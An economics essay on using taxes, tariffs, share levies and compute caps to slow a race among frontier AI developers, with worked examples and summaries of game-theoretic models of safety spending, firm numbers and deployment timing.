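The state could tax the value of AI companies without waiting for profits. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours broad taxes at low rates, argue that existing law will eventually tax this value without a new tax, because investors who sell AI shares can owe tax on their gains. This will take time. Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million shares in Anthropic's offering, worth $2 billion, when the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Even at the top federal rate of 23.8%, the tax on those sales would be under $500 million. The tax also falls on investors when they sell, after the developer has spent their money.

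A levy paid in shares would not depend on a sale. On 1 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz have also proposed a tax on AI companies, payable in shares. Both proposals were designed to give the public a stake in the industry rather than to slow a race. Half of Anthropic would be worth $750 billion at its offer price, while a profits tax would raise nothing.

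In the four-developer example, the levy works like a 50% profits tax with full loss offset, so each developer still spends $18.75 billion and the levy does nothing to slow them down. The state never has to send anyone a refund, because its shares lose value when a developer does badly. The levy also treats start-ups and conglomerates alike.

This depends on the fund taking its shares only once. Suppose the law says that the fund must still own half after every later share sale. A developer that raises x from new investors has to give them shares worth x, while the fund's half stays intact, so the original owners expect only

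50·x/(x+R) − x

Each developer then spends $9.4 billion, half as much as before. Only developers that sell shares to fund their research would be affected. A conglomerate that funds its research from its own profits would behave as if the levy were a one-off, so this version would favour it even more than the loss rules do.

A fund that owned half of every developer could also slow the race by voting for a slower pace. It would have little interest in which developer won, since it would own half of the winner. In the example, a fund that controlled all four developers would cut their $75 billion of spending to almost nothing. But such a fund would also benefit from high AI profits, and a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares might hesitate to pass a safety rule that lowers the shares' price.

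Owning half the shares may not give the fund control, though. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a single special share, which the founders hold through their own company, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A fund with half of the ordinary voting shares would have about a quarter of the votes. A separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Unless Congress overrode these arrangements, the fund would collect its share of the money but have little say over the pace of AI development.

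### Taxes on revenue

Developers have revenue long before they have profits. A 5% tax on revenue would have cost Anthropic about $850 million in the third quarter of 2026, when it made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI would have owed about $500 million on top of its $10.9 billion loss. Even a low tax rate on revenue can take a large share of profit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic an 11% adjusted operating margin for that quarter, so a 5% tax on revenue would have taken almost half of its adjusted profit.

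If the tax lasts long enough to cover the winner's revenue, it taxes the prize with no deduction for costs. At 5%, it cuts each developer's spending in the example from $18.75 billion to $17.8 billion. It treats a start-up and a conglomerate the same because neither can deduct anything.

A tax that applies only to sales during the race could speed it up. A developer has to divide its compute between serving customers and building the next model, and taxing what customers pay but not the eventual prize makes research relatively more attractive. Under Gan's formula, a 30% tax on everything except the contested prize raises the prize's share of developers' potential gains from 50% to 59%. The hurdle for accepting a delay rises from about 8.3% a month to 9.6%.

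A revenue tax is also easier for some companies to avoid. Google can build its models into its search engine and earn the money from advertising, and a tax authority would then have to decide how much of the advertising revenue came from AI. A start-up that sells chatbot subscriptions can't hide its revenue this way. A revenue tax can also tax the same money twice. If Microsoft sells access to an OpenAI model and pays OpenAI part of the price, both companies are taxed on that part unless the law lets Microsoft subtract it.

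A developer with nothing to sell pays no revenue tax, however fast it is developing AI, but it would owe a compute tax from its first training run.

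## Taxes on compute

A government could tax computation directly, but most proposals would tax a proxy, such as chips or electricity, and each of these taxes would affect a different decision.

| What the government taxes | Decision it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | How large a model to train | Running the finished model, and any work that the law doesn't count as training |
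| Chips | How many chips to buy | Chips that developers already own |
| Data-centre electricity | How hard to run the chips, and how efficient they should be | The choice between training a model and serving customers |
| Cloud spending | How much compute to rent | Compute in a developer's own data centres |
| Tokens sold | How much AI customers use | Training |

A tax on computing operations would act most directly on a race. Suppose a developer pays $1 for 10¹⁸ operations, so that a training run of 10²⁷ operations costs $1 billion. A tax of 30 cents per 10¹⁸ operations adds $300 million. If better chips later halve the price of compute, the tax rate rises from 30% to 60%. An electricity tax weakens over time, because newer chips do more operations per kilowatt-hour, which lowers the tax per operation. Ramzanali's list of 34 taxes includes taxes on chips, electricity, cloud computing and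 tokens, but none on training operations.

### A 30% tax in the four-developer example

Suppose that the four developers spend their whole budgets on compute and that the government adds 30% to its price. A dollar now buys 77 cents' worth. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all the compute that the four of them buy, which is

(x/1.3) / ((x+R)/1.3) = x/(x+R)

The 1.3 cancels, so each developer faces the same choice as before the tax. It still spends $18.75 billion and still has a one in four chance of winning, but $4.3 billion of its spending now goes to tax. The remaining $14.4 billion buys 23% less compute than before.

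The state collects $17.3 billion, more than twice what it raised from the 30% profits tax with full loss offset, and each developer still expects to keep $6.25 billion. The developers lose nothing because the tax takes money they would otherwise have spent cancelling out one another's efforts. Their chip and cloud suppliers lose $17.3 billion in sales. The race is as profitable as before, so the tax doesn't discourage any developer from entering it.

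Developers also hire researchers, who can sometimes make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose each developer spends 70% of its budget on compute and 30% on salaries. In the simplest textbook case, it keeps that split after the tax, so its compute falls by 23% and the combined effect of its chips and researchers falls by 17%. If researchers can replace chips more easily than in this case, developers hire more of them and the tax slows the race less.

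The 23% figure also depends on chipmakers responding to the tax by making fewer chips. The supply of critical data-centre inputs can't keep up with demand, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies. In a shortage, chips sell for whatever buyers will pay. If the four developers are willing to spend $75 billion on a fixed stock of chips, the sellers keep $57.7 billion after a 30% tax and the developers get the same chips. The tax would reduce compute only later, if lower earnings led chipmakers to build fewer factories, or if they sold the chips in countries without the tax.

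### How large the tax would have to be

When budgets stay fixed, a tax at rate t divides the compute that a developer can buy by 1 + t. If the compute behind frontier models grows g-fold each year, developers make up the loss in

ln(1+t) / ln(g) years

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, the delays from a compute tax are short.

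| Tax on compute | Compute that a budget buys, compared with no tax | Delay to each new model (months) | Tax collected in the four-developer example ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| 30% | 77% | 2.0 | 17.3 |
| 100% | 50% | 5.2 | 37.5 |
| 400% | 20% | 12 | 60 |
| 2,400% | 4% | 24 | 72 |

A 100% tax therefore delays each model by about five months. The delay would be 7.6 months if compute grew only threefold a year, and 3.6 months if it grew tenfold. Halving the research share in Gan's model caused a similar delay of about four months. The Pigouvian tax of 20 cents on the dollar from the earlier illustration would delay each model by about six weeks.

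A 100% tax on compute delays each new model by about five months, but the models still follow one another as quickly as before. To slow the growth of compute, the tax has to keep rising. Cutting that growth from fivefold to two-and-a-half-fold a year means doubling the after-tax price of compute every year, with a tax of 100% in the first year, 300% in the second and 700% in the third. Holding compute constant would take a tax of 400% in the first year and 2,400% in the second.

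Budgets might not stay fixed either. A developer that believes it needs a certain amount of compute to build a valuable system could raise more money to cover the tax, which would shorten the delay. A lender or investor who doubted that the developer could afford the next model might withdraw. The fixed budget is a middle case between these two, and it follows from assuming that the prize is always worth $100 billion.

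### US charges on chips

In January 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on advanced AI chips, but American AI developers barely pay it. According to Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*, the tariff covers only chips whose speed and memory bandwidth fall within one of two narrow bands. These include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, as Buchwald and Eadicicco reported in *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* (2026), but chips too fast for the upper band are exempt.

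Chips inside the bands are still exempt if they are for US data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, for research in the United States, or for start-ups with less than $1 billion in revenue. In the first half of 2026, importers brought $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units into the country without meaningfully paying the tariff, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*.

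The tariff mainly collects money on chips bound for China. Trump had said that Nvidia could sell the H200 there if the US government took a 25% cut. According to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, the chips must travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, where the tariff applies on arrival. The tariff makes compute more expensive for Chinese developers or reduces Nvidia's profit on the sale, and it does not affect the race among American companies.

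The exemption for data centres may not last. The Commerce Department was due to report on it by 1 July but had published nothing by late August, as Stan noted in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). On 25 November the administration announced new tariffs on 14 economies but exempted most technology, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. The new tariffs do not cover AI servers and chips, but the administration has still not announced the rate of a broader chip tariff, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

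CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers, with no exemption, would amount to a 15.6% tax on building data centres. With fixed budgets and fivefold annual growth in compute, that would delay each model by about a month. CCIA, which wants the exemption kept and widened, expects much more disruption, with about $900 billion of planned US data-centre investment between 2027 and 2031 at risk. The June version of its estimate counted projects that companies would cancel or delay, along with those they would build in another country, which would be a loss to the US economy but could still train models.

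### Taxes on electricity and data centres

Since 1 July 2026, Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the world, has taxed the electricity that data centres use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The tax runs until the end of June 2028. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, calls it the first of its kind. The law, Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), also covers electricity that operators generate themselves, so a data centre can't avoid the tax by building its own power plant.

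Suppose a data centre drawing one gigawatt around the clock costs $9 billion a year, counting chips, buildings and power. It would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its operator would owe Virginia $96 million, or about 1% of its costs. If every frontier developer paid at that rate, each new model would arrive two or three days later. To match a 30% tax on compute, Virginia would have to charge about 31 cents per kilowatt-hour, 28 times the current rate.

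The law also weakens as the industry grows, because Virginia can keep at most $600 million a year, the amount that 55 billion kilowatt-hours would raise. It refunds the rest to operators in proportion to the tax they paid. If data centres used twice that much electricity, the refunds would cut the effective rate to about 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour. Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment, which costs the state more than $1.5 billion a year, according to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*. Even after the new tax, compute in Virginia is cheaper than it would be if data centres paid the ordinary taxes on their equipment.

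In a May 2026 article, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a federal tax on the energy that data centres use (*Warren for TIME*, 2026). She gave no rate, but said that bigger data centres should pay more. She wants the money for health care, education and a jobs guarantee, and says the United States can have the tax and stay competitive in the AI race. In August, Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a bill to tax data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) reports that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. That is about 0.25% of the roughly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies plan to spend on data centres this year.

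That $700 billion figure comes from *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff. The paper is the basis for Senator Wyden's proposed tax, which would take a low single-digit percentage of each data centre's receipts. At 3%, it would delay each model by about a week. The paper also proposes ending companies' ability to deduct the full price of data-centre equipment in the year they buy it, as does a July bill led by Senator Mark Warner. For a profitable company that discounts future money at 10% a year and deducts its chips over the ordinary five-year schedule instead, this is like a 4% tax on chips. A developer with no profits to deduct from would notice little difference at first.

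A company that uses its own data centre to train its own model has no receipts to tax. For large companies, the paper proposes a minimum figure, which the tax authority would work out from the data centre's running costs, part of the cost of its equipment and buildings, and a normal profit margin. If the costs came to $9 billion and the margin were 10%, the company would pay tax on at least $9.9 billion, even if it sold nothing. The rule would cover any business with more than about $25 billion of data-centre assets, and data centres that sell most of their services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Anthropic and OpenAI spend far more than that on renting compute, so a tax of this kind would apply to them whether they rented compute or built their own data centres.

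### Taxes on tokens

Representative Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 6 August with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. A large AI company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is higher. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a site that tracks bills, these rates would apply while the U-4 unemployment rate is 5% or less and increase if it goes higher. U-4 counts people who have given up looking for work as well as those still looking. The tax would start a year after the bill became law, with exceptions for some research and nonprofit uses.

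Casar's bill taxes the higher of two measures to guard against avoidance. He told DealBook, a New York Times newsletter, that this stops companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token" (interview reposted by MATR as *The bill to tax A.I. tokens*, 2026). Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without buying tokens from its developer. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, says that in this case the company running the model pays the tax, but only if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs.

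The bill would probably not tax training. Casar's office describes a tax on the tokens companies sell. PRIA describes a tax on the tokens they process, which is broader because training also processes enormous numbers of tokens. But nobody buys those tokens, so the tax authority would have no market price to apply the 2% to.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax that deliberately exempts AI development. They would add a percentage to the price of tokens at the point of sale, but only when the buyer is the final user, so a company buying tokens to build its own product would pay no tax. They want to raise money as AI displaces workers, without distorting how companies develop AI. Among the taxes they compare, they rate a tax on operations as a high risk to innovation and a token tax as a low one. A government trying to slow a race would prefer the tax on operations for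 that reason.

Like a revenue tax, a token tax that applied only during the race could speed it up, but a 3% tax would have a tiny effect, raising Gan's threshold for accepting a delay from 8.25% to 8.36% a month.

Some people in the industry are willing to pay. Anthropic's Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, told Osmonbekov that his company would pay 10% on its tokens. Bill Gates has also called for a token tax because he thinks the present tax system encourages companies to replace people with machines. A developer can easily accept such a tax if its rivals pay it too, since they can all raise their prices together.

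### How developers could avoid a compute tax

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. A developer could offset a 30% tax with a method that uses 23% less compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms also treble what each operation achieves, the same 100% tax delays each model by about three months instead of five. The tax would also give developers a reason to put more researchers on efficiency, and what they learned would remain useful if a later government repealed the tax.

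A tax on training encourages developers to shift work to activities that the law doesn't define as training. After the main training run, they refine a model by trial and error, generate artificial data for it to learn from, and let the finished model work longer on each answer. Suppose a developer spends $600 million on the main run and $400 million on everything else. A 30% tax on the main run would cost it $180 million, but moving $300 million of that work to later stages would halve the tax. The US chip tariff lists inference (running a finished model), training, simulation and synthetic data generation separately when it defines an exempt data centre. A tax law would have to cover all of these to prevent the shift, but a tax on inference would fall on customers who have nothing to do with the race.

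A threshold would spare small companies and university researchers, but developers could stay below it by splitting up their training. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, a run of 2×10²⁶ operations costs $200 million. If the government charges 30% on operations above 10²⁶, the developer owes $30 million. If it instead trains two models of 10²⁶ operations each and combines them, it owes nothing. The obvious remedy is to apply the threshold to all the compute that a company and its affiliates use in a year. The government then also wouldn't have to decide where one training run stops and the next begins.

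Distillation, training a new model on the answers of an existing one, can give a follower much of the leader's progress at a fraction of the cost. Suppose the leader trains a model for $1 billion and a rival spends $50 million to distil something nearly as good. A 100% compute tax would widen the cost gap from $950 million to $1.9 billion. This might slow the leader, since being first would cost more and gain less. But it would also make staying close behind cheaper relative to leading, and a developer with a rival close behind has more reason to hurry.

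The simplest way to avoid a tax on cloud spending is to own the chips. In the four-developer example, suppose two developers rent their compute and pay a 30% tax on it, while the other two own theirs and pay no tax.

| | Compute each buys ($bn, before tax) | Chance of winning | Expects to keep ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four, no tax | 18.75 | 25% | 6.25 |
| Each renter | 9.9 | 15% | 2.3 |
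| Each owner | 22.7 | 35% | 12.1 |

Total compute falls by only 13%, and the two owners race harder than without the tax. The minimum receipts in the Senate paper would close this gap.

Tariffs also favour companies that design their own chips, because they are a percentage of the import price. If Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000 that costs $10,000 to make, a 25% tariff adds $7,500. A company that designs its own chips, as Google does, can import them at close to what the manufacturer charges and might pay only $2,500. A tariff or sales tax on new chips also doesn't apply to chips that developers already have. If the government announces it a year in advance, developers will buy as many chips as they can before it starts, which speeds up the race during that year.

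Token taxes have their own problems. Only the company that runs a model knows how many tokens it processed, and the same sentence produces different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. Irwin and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check the count, because they already record how much compute their customers use and whether it goes to training or running models. The same records would help enforce a tax on operations. Google runs its models on its own cloud, though, so it would be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to such a company, but without an outside auditor those rules would be much easier to evade.

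### The argument over taxing compute

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a tax would slow the productivity gains from AI, send investment to other countries, do little to protect tax revenue, and address mass unemployment that ITIF considers very unlikely. ITIF calculates that workers' share of national income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax receipts fell, whereas that share has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years.

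The objections about revenue and unemployment don't apply to a tax meant to slow a race. Moving investment abroad is a serious problem for any national tax on racing. The objection about productivity is also strong, because the chips that train frontier models can be used to forecast the weather, detect fraud or help design drugs, and the companies doing that work aren't part of the race. A tax on electricity or tokens would fall on all of them. A tax on very large training runs would spare most of them, but developers can split their runs to stay under its threshold.

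Other economists would rather tax profits. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, whom Leddy quotes, warn that a tax on AI would slow its adoption and might still not raise enough to deal with the national debt. They prefer to change how the country taxes capital in general. The Tax Foundation also prefers a tax on profits, because it doesn't discourage investment the way a tax on equipment does. That makes a profit tax less useful for slowing a race. Economists generally dislike taxing what businesses buy, except when a purchase harms other people. Compute for frontier training may fall under that exception, but most other compute doesn't.

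Casar responds to the criticism that his tax would slow AI down by saying a slowdown would be useful because it would give workers more time to adapt. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which led governments to sign non-proliferation agreements. When DealBook asked about keeping up with China, he answered that a country with mass unemployment or major national security risks wouldn't be leading the world. He prefers taxing tokens to taxing profits because a token tax raises more money as companies use more AI, while profits may have nothing to do with AI. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little money if AI doesn't replace many workers, so a mistaken forecast would do little harm.

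Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff argue that their data-centre tax will not end construction because companies are spending so much and demand is so strong. At a low single-digit rate they are probably right, which makes the tax a dependable source of revenue but a poor way to slow an AI race. Casar's bill includes a rate that rises automatically with unemployment. A government could adapt this to slow frontier training by tying the rate to the growth of training compute instead, but if compute grew fivefold a year, the rate would have to reach 700% in the third year just to halve the pace.

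## When dearer compute makes a race safer

A compute tax also makes safety work more expensive. Developers need chips to test their models, train them to refuse dangerous requests and study how they work, so a tax leaves less compute for these tasks as well as for building more capable models. Whether the models end up safer depends on which of these reductions affects safety more.

### Safety and performance from the same chips

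Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute at a price r and divide it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). A developer's performance p and safety s are

p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety work and performance work. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, so if β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. θ measures the trade-off between safety and performance. At θ = 1, a model that performs twice as well is half as safe unless the developer spends more on safety. A negative θ would mean that better systems are easier to make safe.

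The safety level s is the odds that a developer's system causes no disaster, so s = 4 means four to one, or an 80% chance. A developer's probability of winning, q, is its share of everyone's total performance. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, and σ is the chance that none of them does. With a prize of 1, a developer expects

σ·q − (1−σ)·d − r·(Xₛ+Xₚ)

The winner collects the prize only if there is no disaster, and every developer loses d if there is one. In a second version, only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

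The equations have no simple solution, so Jensen and colleagues wrote a program that adjusts each developer's choices in response to the others' until no developer wants to change. They checked their claims at many parameter settings but did not prove them.

Their main claim concerns identical developers who all pay the same price. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ)·Xₛ^α·Xₚ^(−θβ)

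Suppose a higher price leads a developer to multiply both kinds of compute by c, which is less than one. Its safety is then multiplied by c^(α−θβ). This is an improvement only if the exponent is negative, which means θ > α/β. Jensen and colleagues find the same condition when developers are free to change the mix: a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ exceeds α/β. (Their introduction words the condition differently, but their derivation supports this version.)

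If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. The table shows what happens above and below that value when developers keep the same mix.

| Cut in compute | Tax that causes it, with fixed budgets | Change in odds of safety, θ = 1.5 | Change in odds of safety, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | +2.7% | −2.6% |
| 23% | 30% | +6.8% | −6.3% |
| 50% | 100% | +18.9% | −15.9% |

Even the 100% tax in the last row has only a modest effect on one developer. If the developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, the tax raises that chance to 82.6% or lowers it to 77.1%. With four such developers, any of which could cause a disaster, the chance that all four avoid one starts at 41% and rises to 47% or falls to 35%.

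Developers would also change how they split compute between safety and performance, which weakens both effects. As systems become safer, further safety work is worth less to them, and they move some compute back to performance. If two developers each have a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, and a disaster would harm each of them by as much as the prize is worth, the model's equations imply that a price rise that cuts compute by 10% improves the odds of avoiding disaster by about 1.3% at θ = 1.5, instead of the 2.7% expected if the split stayed the same. At θ = 0.5, the odds fall by 1.8% instead of 2.6%.

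### Cheaper compute for one developer

A government can also change the price of compute for one developer and not the others, sometimes by accident. A tax on cloud spending that misses developers with their own chips gives those developers an advantage much like a subsidy.

Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a safe outcome almost certain. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop focusing on performance and spend its subsidized compute on safety. A smaller subsidy can make things worse, because the rivals neglect safety to keep up. The result for large subsidies assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win. A developer that wanted a more powerful system for its own sake would keep spending on performance after its rivals had given up.

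Jensen and colleagues consider a moderate subsidy that halves the price of compute for either a leader or a laggard that gets half as much performance from the same compute. When the trade-off between safety and performance is strong, helping the leader is safer than helping the laggard, because a bigger lead takes pressure off the leader. When the trade-off is very strong, helping neither is safest. When the trade-off is weak and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the laggard is better, because a laggard that falls further behind cuts corners on safety.

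In the model, a government should favour the more careful developer only in some cases. If being careful means believing that safety is hard to achieve, helping the careful developer is reliably better only when its rival thinks safety is almost trivial to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster. If being careful means expecting to lose more from a disaster, helping the less careful developer is often better, because the careful one, unlike its rival, won't sacrifice much safety to keep up with a subsidised competitor.

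In his own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* (where "safety tax" means the trade-off θ, not a levy), Jensen concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising. He thinks a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

### How many developers are in the race

Developers in the Jensen model can buy as much compute as they like at the going price. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed,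 and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms below which each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI. Above that number, each expects to lose but races anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous when there are more. Restricting resources therefore lowers the risk only above the critical number, and raises it below.

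A simpler race than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose the prize is $100 billion and a disaster costs each developer another $100 billion. A developer that put everything into speed would reach AGI at a rate of 20% a year, and its system would have a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Both figures fall in proportion to the share of its resources it moves to safety. Developers discount future money at 10% a year, and each chooses the split between speed and safety that is best for itself.

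| Developers | Expected gain to each when AGI arrives ($bn) | Risk of disaster | Risk if everyone's resources halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +16.5 | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | −8.4 | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| 6 | −16.8 | 28.7% | 28.1% |

A developer that speeds up gives up whatever it could have expected from letting the race continue. With two developers, this is an expected gain. Halving everyone's resources delays that gain and makes it worth less today, so each developer has less reason to be patient and puts a larger share of its resources into speed. With four developers, AGI is an expected loss, and halving resources postpones it, so developers are less desperate to win before it comes.

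In this example, a fourth developer raises the risk by 1.7 percentage points, while halving everyone's resources lowers it by only 0.4, so keeping the fourth developer out would do more for safety. In the earlier example with a $5 billion cost of entry, a 30% profits tax kept it out, while a compute tax left its expected profit, and so its reason to enter, unchanged. But halving resources also doubles the expected wait for AGI, from 2.3 years to 4.7. The example's risk figures don't include any benefit from this delay, though governments and outside researchers could use the extra time.

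Dziuda draws a similar lesson from the full model. She told UChicago Harris that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public AI project can help in some circumstances, as can a firm's credible commitment to go slowly, because its rivals slow down in response.

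Economists disagree about whether more competitors always mean more danger. In Polborn's (2025) model, the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The equilibrium depends only on the most reckless competitor.

### Rivals who deploy at a loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the last decision in the race, which is when to deploy. Two rivals can each deploy AGI at a cost I. With probability π, the system does what its developer intended and is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise, a disaster occurs and each rival loses D.

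Suppose the prize is $100 billion, deploying costs $20 billion, the system is 80% likely to be safe, a disaster costs each rival $500 billion and the follower gets nothing. In billions, the two choices are worth

Deploy first: 0.8·100 − 0.2·500 − 20 = −40

Let the rival deploy: −0.2·500 = −100

A developer loses either way, but it loses less by going first. The expected cost of disaster, 0.2·500, is the same in both lines, so deploying first is better for any prize above $25 billion, even if a disaster would cost each rival $5 trillion. If a developer compared deploying with nobody deploying, it would wait until the prize reached $150 billion. Tan calls the range from $25 billion to $150 billion the "suicide region". A planner who counted both rivals' losses would wait for a prize of $275 billion.

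The calculation assumes that if one developer waits, the other will deploy. If both waited, neither would lose anything. Tan contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, a US research organisation, on rivals who can still decide whether to race. In their analysis, mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

Tan also assumes that the runner-up gets almost nothing, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than its advocates believe. In the example, a follower that kept 40% of the prize would wait, because it would lose $68 billion by waiting and $72 billion by deploying first. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that firms may also hold back to benefit from their rivals' experiments, although a large first-mover advantage can still make them deploy too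 early. Tan's follower would gain nothing from a rival's experiment, because a disaster ruins both of them.

A compute tax hardly affects this last decision, because by the time a developer considers deploying, it has already paid for the training run and the tax on it. A tax on the $20 billion cost of deployment would have to reach 300% to make waiting as attractive as going first. If the developer believed its rival's system was only 70% likely to be safe, the tax would have to reach 550%. Tan calls this extra motive to go first a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster.

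A tax during training could still help by buying time. Tan assumes that safety improves with the time spent on research, according to

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where τ is the time and λ is the speed of learning. If four years of research make a system 80% likely to be safe, the five-month delay from a 100% compute tax raises that to about 83%. This requires safety researchers to work just as fast with less compute, which contradicts the Jensen model.

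Tan prefers to change the payoffs directly. One option is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize. In the example, that share would have to be 45% to make rivals wait as long as the planner would. Another option is to make a developer deposit money before deploying and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan's formula sets the deposit at 2D, or $1 trillion here, and Tan concedes that no developer could pay the deposit required for a global disaster.

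However, the formula treats the deposit as lost only if the system turns out to be unsafe, whereas under the proposal any developer that deploys without a certificate loses it. A guaranteed loss deters more than a 20% chance of the same loss, so a deposit of $200 billion would be enough, though that is still ten times the cost of deployment.

### Which case is the real one

| | Jensen and colleagues | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Tan |
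|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a system safer | Compute spent on safety | Resources not spent on speed | Time spent on safety research |
| What a developer decides | How much compute to buy, and how to split it | How to split limited resources | When to deploy |
| When less compute lowers the risk | θ is greater than α/β | There are more firms than the critical number | Safety research keeps its pace during the delay |

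A government could test the Jensen condition without estimating α, β and θ separately, by checking whether dangerous failures become more or less common when a developer uses more compute and devotes the same share of it to safety. If they become more common, θ is above the threshold and more expensive compute should make the race safer. For this test, developers would have to disclose how they divide their compute, and testers would need a measure of dangerous failures that is comparable across models.

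The evidence that Jensen and colleagues cite on how safety grows with compute dates from 2021 and 2022. In one study, Bai and colleagues found that as language models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates. But a chatbot that gives fewer harmful answers isn't necessarily less likely to cause a disaster when it can act on its own.

The critical number of firms depends on what developers expect to lose. If there are n developers, a disaster costs each of them L and the prize is V, a developer gains from AGI on average only if the risk of disaster is below

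1/(1 + n·L/V)

With four developers and a disaster as bad as the prize is good, the limit is 20%. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the limit is 2.4%. A regulator could ask executives for their estimates in confidence, but an executive who wanted to avoid restrictions would have a reason to understate the risk.

The most important number in Tan's model is the share the runner-up keeps. In the example, a developer is indifferent between leading and following if the follower's share is 37.5%. Several developers sell competing models today, so the market is far from winner-takes-all. But Tan's argument is about a future system that could give its owner lasting control, and today's sales are weak evidence about such a system.

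It would be easier to find out whether safety research is held back by a lack of chips or a lack of time. If safety teams regularly wait for chips, a compute tax will slow them down, and a government might want to exempt the chips they use. It would then have to check which chips were really used for safety work, because every developer would want to claim the exemption.

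## Caps on training compute compared with taxes

A government can also limit compute by law. Suppose each of the four developers may spend at most $10 billion, all of it on compute. If its rivals each spend $10 billion, a developer would do best by spending about $24.8 billion, so all four spend the full $10 billion allowed. Each still has a 25% chance of winning the $100 billion prize, and its expected profit rises from $6.25 billion to $15 billion.

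A compute tax of 87.5% would cut compute by as much as the cap. Each developer would still spend $18.75 billion, but $8.75 billion of it would go to the state.

| | Total compute ($bn, before tax) | State collects ($bn) | Each expects to keep ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 75 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 87.5% tax on compute | 40 | 35 | 6.25 |
| Cap of $10 billion each | 40 | 0 | 15 |

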